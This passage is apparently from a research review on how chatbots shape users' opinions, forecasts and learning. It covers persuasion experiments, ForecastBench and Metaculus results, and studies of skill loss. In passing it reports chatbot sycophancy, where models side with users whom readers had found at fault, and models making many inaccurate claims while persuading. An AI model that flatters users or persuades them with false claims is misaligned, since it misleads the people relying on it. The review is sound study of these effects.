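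This affects their estimate of how common sycophancy is more than it affects the experiments. Across 11 models, the chatbots sided with the poster in 51% of forum posts where readers had found the poster at fault. That rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's rate for Claude's real conversations about relationships, because Anthropic used different criteria and didn't select conversations where the user was in the wrong.

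### Opinions that nobody asked for

Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise product reviews wants to know what other people thought, but the summary can also influence whether they buy the product. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, tested this at the University of California San Diego. They had 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or a language model's summaries of them. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original review. (The university calls this "32% more likely", but it is 32 percentage points. In relative terms, the summaries made people about 62% more likely to say they would buy.)

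The researchers picked summaries whose tone differed sharply from the original review's, such as positive summaries of negative reviews. Such summaries are rare. In an earlier version of the paper, Alessa and colleagues reported that four small or older models turned negative Amazon reviews positive in only about 1% to 2% of cases. Smaller changes in tone were more common. Three of the models made reviews more positive about as often as more negative, and the fourth mostly toned down praise. The purchase experiment therefore shows that a badly slanted summary can change what people want to buy, not that summaries generally make people buy more.

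It can also be hard to say what counts as slanted. In one of the researchers' examples, a reviewer begins by calling a tablet fun and useful, then complains about its storage and battery, and ends by returning it. The summary mentions a few good points but focuses on the faults and the return. The researchers' software classed the review as neutral and the summary as negative, but a shopper might think the summary was accurate.

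A campaign could also use a chatbot to slant opinions deliberately. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how persuasive chatbots are when told to argue for a position. In this much larger study, which also involved the UK AI Security Institute, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers chose the model's position from 707 across the political spectrum. Participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no such conversation.

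On average, the models moved people about 9 points towards the position. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model, which implies that the message alone moved people about 7 points. The researchers contacted some participants a month after a conversation with GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained. A 10-point shift would have shrunk to about 4 points, which is still a lot for one chat of about nine minutes.

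The models were most persuasive when instructed to use plenty of facts and evidence. This made them 27% more persuasive than telling them to be as persuasive as possible, and worked better than instructions to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values. Giving the models personal information about the participant added less than one point. Across the styles of argument, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

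This seems to conflict with Landes and colleagues' finding that reasons made no difference. The simplest explanation is that people already know most of the relevant facts about selling a laptop to an uncle, but don't know the figures on hospital waiting times. A fact can only change someone's mind if it is new to them. People may also have been impressed by the number of facts without weighing them, as they might be by a long list of references.

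An automated check rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall, but a March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to concentrate on information. The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. More likely, a model that makes 25 claims in a conversation runs out of accurate ones. But the false claims evidently didn't put people off enough to cancel the effect of the rest.

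One objection to these results is that few people hold long political arguments with a chatbot. Participants were paid to have this conversation, while someone at home who wonders about rail fares is more likely to ask just one question. Hackenburg and colleagues call this perhaps the most important limit on their results. They also point out that participants could have stopped after two exchanges but went on for seven on average. That suggests people find such conversations interesting once they are in one, but it doesn't show that they would start one on their own.

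The objection is weaker for short answers, since even the 200-word message changed people's minds. But the model wrote that message to persuade, and chatbots don't normally have instructions to argue for one side. The experiments show what a government, company or campaign could achieve with a chatbot that people already use for other things, but not how far ordinary answers shift people's politics.

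### When a changed opinion is learning

The size of a change of opinion doesn't show whether the change is good. Landes and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which short conversations with ChatGPT reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect had not faded significantly after two months. That is a large effect, and most people would call it learning, because the beliefs were false and the chatbot gave evidence against them.

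For opinions and advice, a more useful question is what changed the person's mind. Landes and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to buy an expensive mountain bike. A friend reminds them that they only need it for a flat, paved ride to work, where a mountain bike would be slow and uncomfortable. The buyer can see that this is true and that it matters, whether or not the friend knows anything about bikes. They have also learned a way of reasoning that they could use again, for example to choose shoes. A chatbot can help in the same way by pointing out a drawback the user had overlooked, or how a quarrel probably looked to their sister.

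A change of opinion is harmful when it rests on something false or on a one-sided selection of facts, and the person would reverse it if they knew. In Hackenburg and colleagues' most persuasive conditions, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them were inaccurate. Someone who changed their mind after such a conversation may have picked up 15 true claims and six or seven false ones, and probably couldn't tell which were which. Even the true claims were selected to support one side.

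Deferring to a recommendation without weighing the reasons falls somewhere in between. Landes and colleagues consider it a poor way to take moral advice, for much the same reasons as Hills does. But a person who moves 7 points on a 100-point scale because an adviser disagrees may just be giving a second opinion some weight.

People can also come to harm without changing their minds. If a chatbot reassures someone who was unsure whether to apologise, that person may hold the same opinion as before but be less likely ever to revise it. An experiment that counts only changes of opinion would miss this. It would also miss what people learn when they hear the best argument against their view and still keep it.

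Researchers could test for some of these differences directly. They could correct a chatbot's false claims and see whether people's opinions move back, or ask people weeks later whether they are glad they took the advice. For quarrels, they could have each person describe the dispute separately to the same chatbot. If it tells each of two sisters that she was right and the other owes her an apology, researchers can tell that it misled at least one of them without having to decide who was right.

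## Studies of people who ask for forecasts

As with advice, nobody can check a forecast when a chatbot gives it. But once researchers know what happened, they can score the forecast and find out whether people were right to rely on it.

### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters usually give a probability, which researchers most often grade with the Brier score. This is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Researchers average the scores over many questions. Lower is better, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

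Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the best average score by stating the probability they believe. If the chance of rain is 70%, a forecaster who says so will score 0.21 on average. One who says 100% to sound decisive will score 0.30, and one who says 50% to be safe will score 0.25.

### How well AI systems forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with the public and with "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better), and projected that models would catch up in late 2026. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were already statistically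 level with the superforecasters by July 2026. The leading system came from the company Cassi AI.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* explains that the institute now converts Brier scores into an index on which always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), and this formula gives the last column. This autumn's standings come from Harford's (2026) *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*

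| | Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialised AI system | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| General models with no special tuning | just over 61 | about 0.15 |

The last two rows are close, and a year earlier the institute had ranked many models ahead of the public, so it is safest to treat the two groups as roughly equal. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of research by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that ForecastBench runs its standard models without access to news, so the figure for general models may be too low for a chatbot that can search the web. The institute also scores the median of many people's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than one person's guess.

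Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters last took part in ForecastBench in 2024. The company has an interest in the result, but the objection is fair because the AI systems answered different questions from the people, and the institute acknowledges that its adjustment for difficulty grows less reliable over time. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts this autumn.

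About half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, where the current price or consensus serves as a probability. Forecasters see that figure. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that by August, 442 of them had scored worse than they would have by copying it, and none had clearly beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Their similar scores on these questions may therefore show only that both stayed close to the market figure when it was good. If a busy market already covers a question, a user can probably do as well by looking up the price as by asking a chatbot.

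Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by giving people and AI systems the same questions at about the same time. In its tournaments, programmers enter bots that must forecast without human help. Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best bots and compares them with those of ten "Pros", people it chose for their forecasting records. One question, listed in Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*, was how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026.

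On yes-or-no questions, the bots' score is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* is the probability the bots gave to what happened and *p* is the probability the Pros gave it. A score of zero is a draw. The scores below are from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and the last column converts them to probabilities.

| Season | Bot team's average score | If the Pros gave what happened 70%, the bots gave it |
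|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. The Pros' lead in the last two seasons was small enough to be chance. They still do better as individuals, but nine of the ten finished ahead of every bot in the spring and only four did in the summer. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes a bot, reports that bots also held five of the top ten places in another contest, the summer Metaculus Cup, in late August. Papers that rank AI systems well below experts are therefore out of date, even *AI forecasting in 2026*, which covers research up to May and has the Pros well ahead.

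Most people don't use these specialised systems, which run many searches and combine several forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. The spring tournament gives some evidence that the gap is small. A simple bot came 18th out of 173. It gave GPT-5.1 a news search and a short set of instructions, and combined five of its answers.

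### Forecasting with an assistant

The main experiment on how well people use AI forecasts is by Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI-augmented predictions*. In November 2023, they asked 991 people to predict six numbers for the end of December, including how many migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean that month and the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble.

Two groups had a chatbot running GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the best models, without internet access. The researchers instructed one group's chatbot to follow the habits of superforecasters, such as starting from how often similar things have happened. They told the other group's chatbot to be overconfident and ignore such base rates. The control group had a much weaker model with instructions not to forecast at all.

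The overconfident assistant was a very poor forecaster. When the researchers asked it directly, it predicted nearly six times as many migrants as arrived, while the superforecasting assistant's prediction was only 20% too high. Yet compared with people who used the weak model, people's average error was 24% lower with the superforecasting assistant and 28% lower with the overconfident one. The difference between the two assistants was small enough to be due to chance.

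Much of this odd result comes from one question, which asked for Bitcoin's "hash rate", a measure of the computing power behind the currency. Many people seem to have given Bitcoin's price in dollars instead, which is a far smaller number. The median answer in the overconfident assistant's group was about 100,000 times higher than in the other groups, and happened to be closer to the truth. The table shows the errors with and without that question, as multiples of how much the control group's errors varied.

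| Average error | Weak model | Superforecasting assistant | Overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Individuals, without Bitcoin | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Group median, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Group median, without Bitcoin | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Without the Bitcoin question, the superforecasting assistant reduced individuals' errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues hadn't planned to leave the question out, and dropping a question after seeing the results can produce almost any conclusion. The confusion with the price is a good reason to drop this one, but it would take another experiment to show that the better assistant helped more. Both assistants helped more than the weak model, with or without the question.

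It is still surprising that such a bad assistant helped at all. The researchers suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty made people think harder. A simpler possibility is that many people didn't know the right order of magnitude. The overconfident assistant's forecast for the number of commercial flights in a day was 46% too high, but it could still help someone who didn't know whether there were a thousand or a hundred thousand. That assistant gave almost no help with the number of migrants, where its forecast was much further out, and people who used it did somewhat worse than the control group on the rouble question.

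The experiment can't show that people forecast better with a chatbot than alone, because every participant had one. The researchers gave the control group a chatbot so that everyone would put similar effort into the questions. They think it unlikely that the assistants made people's forecasts worse than working alone would have, but acknowledge that the data can't rule it out. The control group's model was also weaker and not allowed to forecast, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a more capable model from the benefit of seeing a forecast. Later writers have overlooked the lack of a group working without AI. For example, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026), in *Programming Prescience*, cite the experiment as evidence that people did better with AI than alone.

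The study also provides little evidence about reliance. Schoenegger and colleagues compared how accurate people's forecasts were, not how often people adopted the assistant's number, so the study has no figure to compare with the follow rates from experiments on factual questions.

### Errors that everyone shares

The last row of the table suggests a different danger, that advice can improve each person's forecast but make the group's worse. Without the Bitcoin question, the average person with the overconfident assistant was more accurate than the average person with the weak model, but the group's median forecast was nearly twice as far from the correct answer. With all six questions, the result was reversed, so Schoenegger and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about groups. But there is a good mathematical reason to expect that this can happen.

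The average of many people's forecasts is often very accurate because some guess too high and others too low. This works only if they make different mistakes. Suppose *n* people forecast the same number. Their individual errors have a typical size (standard deviation) of *s*, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*. The variance of the average error is then

*s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*

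This is because the variance of the total error is the sum of *n* terms of size *s*², one for each person, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of size *rs*², one for each ordered pair of people. Dividing the total by *n* to get the average divides the variance by *n*².

If 100 people each have a typical error of 20 points and their errors are unrelated, the typical error of their average is 2 points. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, it is about 11 points. Adding more people then hardly helps, because the error can't fall below 20 × √0.3, which is also about 11.

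Now suppose that the 100 people with unrelated errors all ask the same chatbot, whose typical error is 10 points, and copy its answer. Each person's error halves, but the error in the average of their forecasts rises from 2 points to 10. This can happen even if nobody accepts an obviously bad answer. It would matter to anyone who uses the average, such as a company that surveys its managers about next year's sales.

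People could avoid some of this by asking several chatbots, if the chatbots make different mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested this on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for every question. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and was about the same when he left out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. By the formula, three forecasts with that correlation are worth only about 1.2 independent ones, though Spiro gives 1.3. Earlier research found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, and from this comparison he concludes that the three models are in effect one forecaster with some random variation.

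That comparison is weaker than it looks. Spiro measured each error as the probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. All three models face the same outcome, so when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecast is too low. If two people each tossed their own coin to choose between 30% and 70%, and half of the events happened, the correlation between their errors would be about 0.86, even though their forecasts were independent. A correlation of 0.77 may therefore arise largely because the events were hard to predict. To show that the models share more mistakes than people do, Spiro would have to calculate the correlation for individual people on the same questions.

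Other evidence suggests that models share some mistakes. All three of Spiro's models gave too high a probability of "yes" on average. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had groups of three models forecast 202 questions, read one another's reasoning and then forecast again. Groups of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5 improved by about 4%, though the result was statistically clear in only one of two versions of the test. Groups of three copies of one model didn't improve. Asking a second company's chatbot therefore seems to help a little, but asking the same one again doesn't help much.

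Spiro also checked whether human forecasts had moved towards the models'. He compared the Metaculus community's forecasts on 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, using the last forecast before that month and the first after 1 February 2023. The forecasts had moved slightly towards the models' answers, but also towards what eventually happened, as forecasts normally do when news comes in. After allowing for this, Spiro found no clear sign that the models had influenced them.

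Spiro calculated that the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. It also covers only about the first two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few forecasters can have depended on it and the models whose answers he used didn't exist yet. Metaculus users were also much better forecasters than those models, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.161 for the best of the three, so they had little reason to copy them. We can learn almost nothing from the result about people in late 2026, when the best AI systems are as good as the experts and copying them looks much more sensible.

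The same paper also compares the models' errors with those Metaculus users made before ChatGPT was released. Both overestimated and underestimated the chance of "yes" on much the same subjects. On technology questions, for example, both put it about 25 points too high on average. Spiro thinks the models learned these biases from human writing, but the comparison covers only five subjects, so it is only weak evidence. If he is right, a chatbot's agreement with a user's hunch should reassure them less than agreement from a friend who reached the same view independently.

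### The people who build forecasting bots

Forecasting bots can also copy people. Dhawka and colleagues interviewed 15 builders whose bots had recently won prizes in a forecasting tournament. Several had told their bots to start from the human community's forecast, until the platform hid it from them, and some used prices from prediction markets. One builder said that AI forecasts had affected the community's forecast so much that it was no longer a reliable way to test a bot.

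Good research seems to have mattered more than elaborate reasoning. One of the best bots had to forecast how many places a web page would list. It counted 29 dots on the page's map, found out who maintained the page and saw on LinkedIn that he had changed jobs. It concluded that he probably wouldn't update the page, and gave 29 a probability of 90%. Its builder said that whenever he tried "to do something fancy", the result was worse than when he left the model to work on its own. Another builder's bot, which combined 54 predictions for each question, was among the less successful in the group.

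The bot builders interviewed were skilled and had money at stake, but they still found it hard to tell whether their bots were any good. Testing a bot on past questions is unreliable because the bot may find the answers online, and one builder paid about $100 to test a set of 100 questions. Most builders read their bot's output, and once it was running they mainly looked at forecasts that seemed strange.

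Some mistaken forecasts look normal. One bot was almost certain that Google's share price would rise above a given level because it had done so in the past, although the question was about the future. Another bot had a fault that damaged the instructions to its model. The model still produced a forecast, which the bot's builder said was probably much worse, but not noticeably so. The 15 builders were all prize-winners, so less successful builders may miss even more mistakes.

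### Asking what will happen at home

Very little research covers ordinary users who ask a chatbot what will happen. The records of real conversations described earlier don't count forecasts separately, so it isn't clear how often people ask for them. Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment is the closest thing to a test of how people use the answers. Its participants were given a model from 2023 and questions they hadn't chosen, and they had no decision to make. Dhawka and colleagues call for studies of how users engage with AI forecasts.

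Users also get little feedback. Jones and colleagues' participants could learn which chatbot to trust because they saw the right answer after each conversation. With a forecast, the answer may come a year later, when the user has forgotten what the chatbot said. Even someone who kept careful notes would need about 80 forecasts that the chatbot called 70% likely to find out whether such things happen 70% of the time or only 60%. Until then, they can judge only by the wording, and people tend to rely on answers that sound certain.

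The tournaments may not be a good guide to the questions people ask at home. Thousands of people write about Tesla's deliveries, but a question such as "Will my landlord sell the flat this year?" depends on facts that only a few people know. The user may know some of these facts, such as that the landlord has just had the building valued, but can't assume the chatbot has considered any they haven't mentioned. Most ForecastBench questions with known answers also looked only a short way ahead, as Good Judgment notes, whereas someone choosing a career wants to know about the next 20 years.

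People who want a forecast often need to know what will happen if they do something. Someone considering a move to another city may ask whether they will be happier there, and they can't learn that from a general forecast about the city. Alexander lists such conditional forecasts first among the things AI systems have yet to show they can do. These forecasts are hard to score because, as with advice, nobody sees how the other choice would have turned out.

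Researchers could measure reliance on forecasts with the method they use for opinions, by randomly showing people a chatbot's forecast that is higher or lower than their own. Months later, they could score the forecasts people made before and after seeing the chatbot's, to see whether people had moved further towards good forecasts than bad ones. They would also need a group that made both forecasts alone, which Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment lacked.

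Harford argues that much of a forecast's value lies in working it out, and that people miss this when they ask for a number, just as they miss the value of writing an essay when a chatbot writes it for them. He cites research by Tetlock and others in which taking part in forecasting tournaments made people less politically polarised, presumably because forecasting well requires an open mind. Someone who works out how likely their firm is to lose its biggest customer may also think about what they would do if it happened. Only asking for the probability may give them a more accurate number but leave them less prepared.

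## What people can do after the chatbot is gone

Harford worries that people who only ask for the number in a forecast miss what they would have learned by working it out. The same worry applies to other questions. To test it, researchers usually randomly assign people to practise or study either with a chatbot or without one, then give everyone the same test with no help.

If the chatbot group does worse on that test, they may have tried less hard, learned less or lost a skill they already had. An invented example shows how easily missed learning can look like a lost skill. Three groups take an arithmetic test before and after an hour spent in different ways:

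| How they spent the hour | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Practising alone | 60% | 70% |
| Practising with a chatbot | 60% | 62% |
| Watching television | 60% | 60% |

The people with the chatbot end up 8 points behind those who practised alone because they missed some useful practice, but they are no worse at arithmetic than before. To show that the chatbot had damaged their skill, researchers would have to find that they did worse than the people who watched television instead of practising. The main experiments described below had no group like that.

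### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured effort by counting how often people skipped a problem. They ran three experiments with 1,222 Americans, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension, each lasting about 15 minutes. In the first, people in the AI group solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 available. The chatbot already had each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then lost access to it and did three more problems alone. A control group did all 15 without help. Nobody lost money for a wrong answer or a skipped problem.

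| On the problems everyone did alone | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Solved, AI group | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved, control group | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Skipped, AI group | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped, control group | 11% | 7% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone in the AI group who was bad at fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. They excluded 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so more of the weakest people remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, everyone first did three easy problems alone, and the researchers used those to decide whom to exclude. The gap shrank to 6 points, and the difference in skipping was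 small enough to be due to chance. In the reading experiment, both differences were clear.

Skipped problems count as unsolved, so the extra skipping can explain at most about half of the gap in each experiment, and wrong answers account for the rest.

Some details of the design may have widened the gap. In the second experiment, the instructions urged the control group to use pen and paper and take their time, but told the AI group to use the AI however they liked. One of the three final fraction problems had also appeared during practice, so the control group had already tried to work it out themselves. Losing a helpful assistant is also more annoying than losing a panel of worked examples, as the control group did, and annoyed people may skip more problems. Right answers earned nothing extra, so the experiments don't show whether people would have given up when something depended on the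 result.

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used it:

| Main use of the AI | People | Solved alone | Skipped | Change in share solved since the first three problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 189 | 65% | 13% | 11 points lower |
| Getting hints or clarifications | 82 | 76% | 5% | 5 points higher |
| Didn't use it | 37 | 89% | 7% | 11 points higher |
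| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% | 1 point higher |

People who asked for answers did worst, and people who asked for hints did about as well as the control group. But people chose for themselves how to use the AI, so this doesn't show that asking for hints protects them. The people who didn't use the AI scored 12 points higher than the control group, which also worked alone, so avoiding the AI can't explain the difference. They were probably better at fractions or more willing to try. The people who asked for answers may have been worse at fractions or less willing to try from the start. All the groups did about equally well on the first three problems, but those were easy, so the similar scores are weak evidence that the groups started out equal.

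Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get answers in seconds come to find unaided work slow, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. They didn't test either idea. They tested people immediately after removing the AI, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts until the next day. People probably didn't forget how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour, so the results are better evidence of reduced effort and missed practice than of lost skill. Grace Liu, the study's first author, told Live Science in *10 minutes is all it takes* (2026) that people may build weaker skills over time if AI routinely removes the "productive struggle".

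### Learning from a summary

Most adults have already learned fractions, but Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, studied people learning something new, usually how to do something, such as plant a vegetable garden. Across seven experiments with 10,462 participants, some learned from a chatbot's summary and others from web links. In most of the experiments, participants could spend as long as they liked learning, and then wrote advice for a friend.

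The people who had used a chatbot spent less time learning and felt they had learned less. They also put less thought into their advice, which was shorter, contained fewer facts and was more like everyone else's. In one experiment, 1,501 readers who didn't know how the writers had learned about the topic rated the chatbot users' advice less helpful, informative and trustworthy, according to infoDOCKET (2025).

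People gained shallower knowledge from AI summaries than from web search even when both contained the same facts. To rule out the possibility that search turns up more varied information, researchers gave 1,979 people the same facts either as a set of linked websites or as a summary, as Hedrih (2026) describes in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*. The difference also appeared when everyone used Google but some saw its AI Overview instead of ordinary results. Adding links to the chatbot's summaries didn't help, because people who had read a summary had little interest in opening them, writes Melumad (2025) in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*.

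However, advice is an indirect measure of knowledge. Someone may know a lot about growing vegetables and still write only three sentences to an imaginary friend, especially if writing more doesn't increase their pay. A test of what people knew would have helped show whether the chatbot users had learned less or just put less effort into writing. They also stopped sooner, and might have learned as much as the others if they had continued for as long. But stopping early is an effect of convenient answers, and people at home can also stop whenever they like.

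Melumad recommends chatbots for quick factual answers but thinks that relying on their summaries alone is a poor way to learn a subject in depth.

### The essay study

The best-known study of how ChatGPT affects its users is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab. Fifty-four people wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble remembering what they had written, according to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their use of AI. Some of these effects lingered when they later wrote without ChatGPT, which Kosmyna and colleagues called "cognitive debt".

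Much of this is to be expected when people have help. They have less reason to remember a sentence that ChatGPT wrote. Weaker connectivity during a task may mean only that the task was easier, and it doesn't show that anyone became worse at writing.

The final session is the most important because people who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it. Only 18 of the 54 participants took part, and some of those switched from no tool to ChatGPT instead. The former ChatGPT users had also had less practice at writing unaided during the earlier sessions, so even a reliable difference between them and the people who had written alone could be due to practice.

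Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, criticise the study's small sample, its analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in its reported results. They also say that the paper describes parts of its procedure in too little detail and that its analyses are hard to reproduce. The study justifies a larger one but can't support the claim that ChatGPT damages people's brains.

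### When people learn more with a chatbot

Other experiments have found that people do better on their own after using a chatbot. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. All of them could use the web, and half could also use AI. Immediately afterwards, the students took a short test without help. About a week later, they took another test and wrote a new essay, again without help.

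Students without AI got 56% of the questions right on the first test and 50% on the second. Being allowed to use AI raised these scores by about 7 and 5 percentage points. A week later, the AI group's essays were clearer and more relevant to the question. Graders also gave them slightly higher marks for overall quality, but that difference could have been chance. These results are averages for everyone allowed to use AI, including the roughly one-third who didn't use it.

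More students in the AI group broke the rules during the first test, for example by looking things up. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could account for up to a third of the gain on that test. Rule-breaking is less likely to explain the results a week later.

The students with AI spent as long on the task as the others, about 33 minutes, but they spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. In Melumad and Yun's experiments, people with a chatbot finished sooner, which may explain why the two studies seem to reach opposite results. A chatbot may help people learn more per minute but lead them to spend fewer minutes learning. Contractor and Reyes make the same point about their own results, and don't claim that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

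Students with the lowest grades or admission test scores gained almost nothing on the first test, and most of the benefit went to stronger students. That may be because stronger students ask better questions, though the researchers didn't test this.

Contractor and Reyes used a language model to classify the students' conversations with ChatGPT. It classed 49% of the users as working with the AI, mostly by asking for explanations, and 32% as having it do the work. A week later, the students who had asked for explanations had kept more of their advantage. But the difference was modest, with test gains of 0.29 and 0.19 standard deviations, and neither gain was clearly different from zero. As in the fractions experiment, the students chose how to use the AI, so the results can't show that asking for explanations caused the better scores.

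An experiment in Turkish high schools is more informative because the researchers decided which kind of chatbot each student got. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some students ordinary GPT-4 for maths practice and others a version that gave teacher-written hints instead of solutions. Students with ordinary GPT-4 solved more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on a later exam taken without AI. That is enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The version with hints partly prevented this harm. The experiment is good evidence that hints are safer than answers, but not that students with hints learn more than students who practise without AI.

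Other trials that Contractor and Reyes reviewed found evidence of a benefit. An AI tutor based on a course's own textbook raised exam results by 0.34 standard deviations. Teacher-guided classroom practice with a chatbot raised test scores by 0.21 to 0.26 standard deviations, though the teacher may account for some of that gain. People who had practised with AI also retained the smaller skills of writing cover letters, tested a day later, and modifying computer code, tested a week later.

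Across 13 randomised experiments, the average effect was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations, which would move an average student to about the 57th percentile. But that average includes both ordinary chatbots and specially designed tutors, and some learners did worse with AI. For example, software engineers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with an AI assistant did substantially worse on a later test without it.

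The results can vary widely in medical and nursing education. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combined 12 trials, with 955 participants, of study aids based on language models. The average gain in knowledge was 0.53 standard deviations, but the review estimates that the true effect in a new setting could be anywhere from a loss of 0.81 to a gain of 1.88. It rates the certainty of the evidence as very low. A university that bought such a study aid because of the average gain could easily get one that didn't help its students or left them knowing less.

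The Middlebury students had little else to do in the laboratory, which may be why those with AI didn't finish sooner. At home, students can use AI to save time. *PAUSE* describes an analysis of 3.2 million exercises done with a tutoring program over ten years, which seems to be the study of schoolwork discussed earlier. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could do for them, and they retained less. The analysis covers a far longer period than any of the experiments, but it compares students before and after ChatGPT, and other things in their lives changed too. Another study in Contractor and Reyes' review found that AI raised homework marks but lowered exam results. The losses were mostly among students who finished their homework suspiciously fast and got high marks for it.

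### Losing a skill people already had

Press reports often describe a study of fake news as evidence that AI makes people worse at something they could already do. In the study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) tested 67 people in the United States and Britain in three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session, participants judged whether four news pictures and their headlines were real or fake, discussed each one with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and judged it again. They then judged some new items without the chatbot.

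The chatbot was meant to persuade people of the right answer, and the researchers had already removed the items it got wrong. It raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. But accuracy on the new items at the end of each session was 15 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of this decline was on fake items. People did no better on the real items, so they hadn't simply become more inclined to call everything real.

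The best measure of a lasting change is how well people did at the start of each session, two weeks after they had last used the chatbot. That accuracy fell by 7 points over the month, but the difference could be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 15 points to a gain of about 2. *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, from MIT News, reports that performance fell by 15 points "compared to before the study started", but the two scores behind that figure both come from judgements people made just after talking to the chatbot.

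Rani and colleagues recognise that people seemed to recover between sessions, and that the sharper decline may partly reflect tiredness or a short-lived dependence on the chatbot. Each session took about 40 minutes, and people may have been bored by the third. The new items may also have been harder in the last session. The study had no group that judged the same items for a month without a chatbot, which would have shown whether boredom or harder items mattered. Its more reliable result is that a dozen conversations about fake news didn't make people detectably better at spotting it.

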